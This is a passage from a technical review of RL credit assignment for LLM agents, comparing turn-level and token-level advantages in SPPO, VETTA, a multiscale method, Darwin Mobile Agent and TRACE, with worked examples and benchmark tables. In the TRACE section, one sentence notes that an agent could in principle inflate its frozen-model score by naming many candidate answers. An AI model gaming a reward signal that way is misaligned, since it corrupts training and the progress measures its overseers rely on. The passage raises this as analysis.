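SPPO's critic was only moderately accurate. On 200 prompts with 64 attempts each, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the true success rates. It predicted about 0.5 for problems that the policy almost never solved, so each wrong answer got an advantage of about −0.5. GRPO would not penalize these answers when the whole group fails, so SPPO's updates are noisier on such problems.

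### Where an agent's values change

For agents, a turn is a natural unit because new information from outside arrives only between turns. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined whether a critic's predictions follow this structure. They collected 2,048 trajectories, containing 16,323 turns, from eight checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter search agent. In 93.8% of the trajectories, the predictions varied more between turns than within them. Yet changes at turn boundaries accounted for only 9.2% of the total squared change in predictions from one token to the next.

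These figures measure different things. Suppose an agent takes two turns of 500 tokens each. The critic's prediction alternates between 0.28 and 0.32 in the first turn and between 0.58 and 0.62 in the second. The turn averages are 0.30 and 0.60, so about 98% of the variance lies between the turns. The step across the boundary, from 0.32 to 0.58, has a squared change of 0.068. Each of the 998 steps within the turns has a squared change of 0.0016, but these add up to 1.6, so the boundary accounts for about 4% of the total squared change. The small steps alternate in sign and cancel when added, but their squares are all positive and accumulate.

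Values also vary within turns, and the average jump at a turn boundary was larger than the average spread within a turn in only 22.4% of trajectories. All these numbers describe the critic's predictions, not true values from repeated continuations. A critic that misses changes within a turn would make the turns look more uniform than they are.

### Combining turn and token advantages

Ren and colleagues and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, arrived at the same formula in October 2026. For token j of turn k, the advantage is

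$$\hat A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\,\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_k^{\text{token}}\big)$$

where the bar marks the average over the turn and α sets the strength of the token part. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.3 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so with α = 1 the tokens get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. These still average 0.3. The turn advantage sets the overall credit, and the token advantages only redistribute it.

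The multiscale method of Ren and colleagues uses one critic, which predicts a value at every token and learns only from final rewards. The turn advantages use the critic's predictions at the starts of turns, with λ = 0.8 per turn, which gives them a reach of about five turns. The token advantages use λ = 0.95 and stop at the end of the turn. The method also applies PPO's clipping to the probability ratio of each complete turn rather than each token.

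VETTA has two value heads on a shared transformer, one for turns and one for tokens. The turn head uses a discount and a λ of 0.95, and the token head sets both to 1. With these settings, every token in a turn has the same observed return. Subtracting the average cancels that return and leaves the turn's average predicted value minus the prediction at each token. How credit is divided within a turn therefore depends entirely on the critic.

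An example from Ren and colleagues shows how this dependence can push training in the wrong direction. In a turn of four tokens, the first token decides whether the reward will be 0.55 or 0.45, and the rest are fixed. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start of the turn, but within the turn it wrongly predicts 0.35 after the good token and 0.65 after the bad one. With λ = 0.8, the ordinary token-level advantage of the good token is −0.048, so training makes that token less likely. The turn advantage is +0.05, the correct value.

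Ren and colleagues use the example to argue for turn advantages, but their full method also fails on it. With its usual settings, α = 1 and λ = 0.95 within the turn, the good token gets an advantage of about −0.08. Adding token credit brings back the critic's errors within the turn, so it helps only if the critic's predictions there are right often enough.

### Results on games and web research

Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. The table shows success rates.

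| Method | Sokoban, sparse reward (%) | Sokoban, dense reward (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| PPO with token values | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| PPO with turn values | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Most of the gain over token-level PPO came from valuing turns. Restoring token credit added 1.5 to 6.8 points. On web-research questions, Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their 4-billion-parameter agent:

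| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | GAIA (%) | HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 | 8.5 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| Multiscale, turn advantages only | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| Multiscale, turn and token advantages | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |

Here turn advantages alone beat PPO by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and token credit added another 2.0 to 6.3 points. Turn length may explain the difference. The search agent is a reasoning model that can write a long argument before each query, so one shared advantage would cover many separate choices.

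Both sets of results are less certain than they look. Ren and colleagues ran each setting once and reported the best checkpoint. Chen and colleagues' error margins for Sokoban cover repeated sampling from one trained model, not repeated training. An ablation on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, suggests that results are sensitive to small changes in the critic. A policy trained on turn advantages alone succeeded 68.0% of the time when the critic learned only turn values, but 59.8% when the critic also learned token values. Subtracting the average clearly mattered in the same experiment, where the success rate was 72.8% with the full formula and 55.0% when the two advantages were added directly.

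VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers on the text tasks. On household tasks, this cut the median time for running and updating the critic from 152 to 20 seconds per training step, and the agent succeeded more often than with a full-depth critic. The same was true on WebShop. This result seems to conflict with Shan and colleagues' argument that critics need to reason at length. But progress in a shopping or household task is probably easier to judge from the text than progress in a mathematical argument.

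### Starting values and interrupted episodes

A critic for agents can also fail before training has properly begun. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (June 2026) describes experiments with a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates Android phones. Its critic predicts a value at every token, and advantages pass back through all the turns of a task. Another language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

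With a randomly initialized critic and no warm-up, the policy collapsed immediately. Random predictions can fall outside the range of possible returns, which produces large false advantages. As in ByteDance's work on initialization bias, training the critic first prevented the collapse. Starting the critic with a constant prediction of 0.1 also prevented it, and was much simpler. A constant critic cannot favour one token over another by mistake, and 0.1 was probably close to the truth because the researchers had chosen tasks with low but non-zero success rates. With the constant start, the policy learned faster than with a warm-up because it could start improving at once.

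The researchers also compared two ways to handle episodes that ended early for outside reasons, such as a system crash. One used the critic's prediction in place of the missing rewards, which should be the right choice in theory, and the other set the future value to zero. Using zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate, even though it penalizes actions that had nothing to do with the crash. Zero is a reasonable guess when most attempts fail, but it would be a larger error for an agent that usually succeeds.

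### Turn values from a frozen model

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, removed the trained critic but kept turn-level values. Their search agents train on questions with known short answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model computes how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has done and found so far. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer y*, the remaining gap and the value are

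$$d_k = 0.1 - \ell(y^* \mid s_k), \qquad V(s_k) = \log \frac{d_0}{d_k}$$

The credit for a turn is the change in V, which equals log(d_k/d_{k+1}). Retrieving a page that reduces the gap d from 2 to 1 earns 0.69, while retrieving one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. A turn that makes the answer less probable gets negative credit. The credits add up to the total change in value, so an agent cannot raise the sum by repeating searches that find nothing new.

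A search often returns only a list of links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one of them. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, although the credits then no longer keep their exact sum. They scale this signal to a fifth of its size and add it to GRPO's group-relative advantage, so the final answer still matters most.

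On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO and 7.2% before training. A 30-billion-parameter agent scored 42.6%, compared with 36.4% for GRPO. The smaller agent scored only 32.4% when the value was the plain change in log-probability. Looking too far ahead also lowered scores, and the longest look-ahead tested scored 28.9%, below GRPO.

Because the model is frozen, its errors cannot feed back into its training. But its score measures whether the evidence makes the answer predictable, not whether this policy will find the answer. The model's input also includes the agent's own writing, so an agent could in principle raise the score by naming many candidate answers. Tao and colleagues limit their claims to short, known answers. A programming task may have many correct solutions, so the probability of any one of them would be a poor measure of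 progress.

### Who learns the value, and over how many steps

The table compares the methods on a 10,000-token task split into 20 turns, except for SPPO, where the task is a single answer of the same length. A critic trained only on final rewards counts as one link.

| Method | Source of the values | Links in the critic's training | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | Two trained turn-level critics | 20 | About 100 times fewer samples than PPO |
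| SPPO | Trained critic that reads only the prompt | 1 | 0.7 to 1.0 points over GRPO, 5.9 times as fast |
| VETTA | Trained critic with turn and token heads | About 2 for turns, 1 for tokens | 1.5 to 6.8 points over PPO with turn values |
| Multiscale | Trained token-level critic | 1 | 7.2 points over PPO on BrowseComp-Plus (4 billion parameters) |
| TRACE | Frozen language model | None | 5.6 points over GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus (4 billion parameters) |

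Only ArCHer relies fully on bootstrapping from turn to turn. The 2026 critics learn mostly or entirely from observed rewards, so their gains come more from how the policy uses the values than from a shorter bootstrapping chain in the critic's training. The gains also can't be compared between papers. On BrowseComp-Plus, with 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, GRPO scored 30.0% in the TRACE experiments and 39.3% in the multiscale ones, a larger difference than either new method's gain over GRPO.
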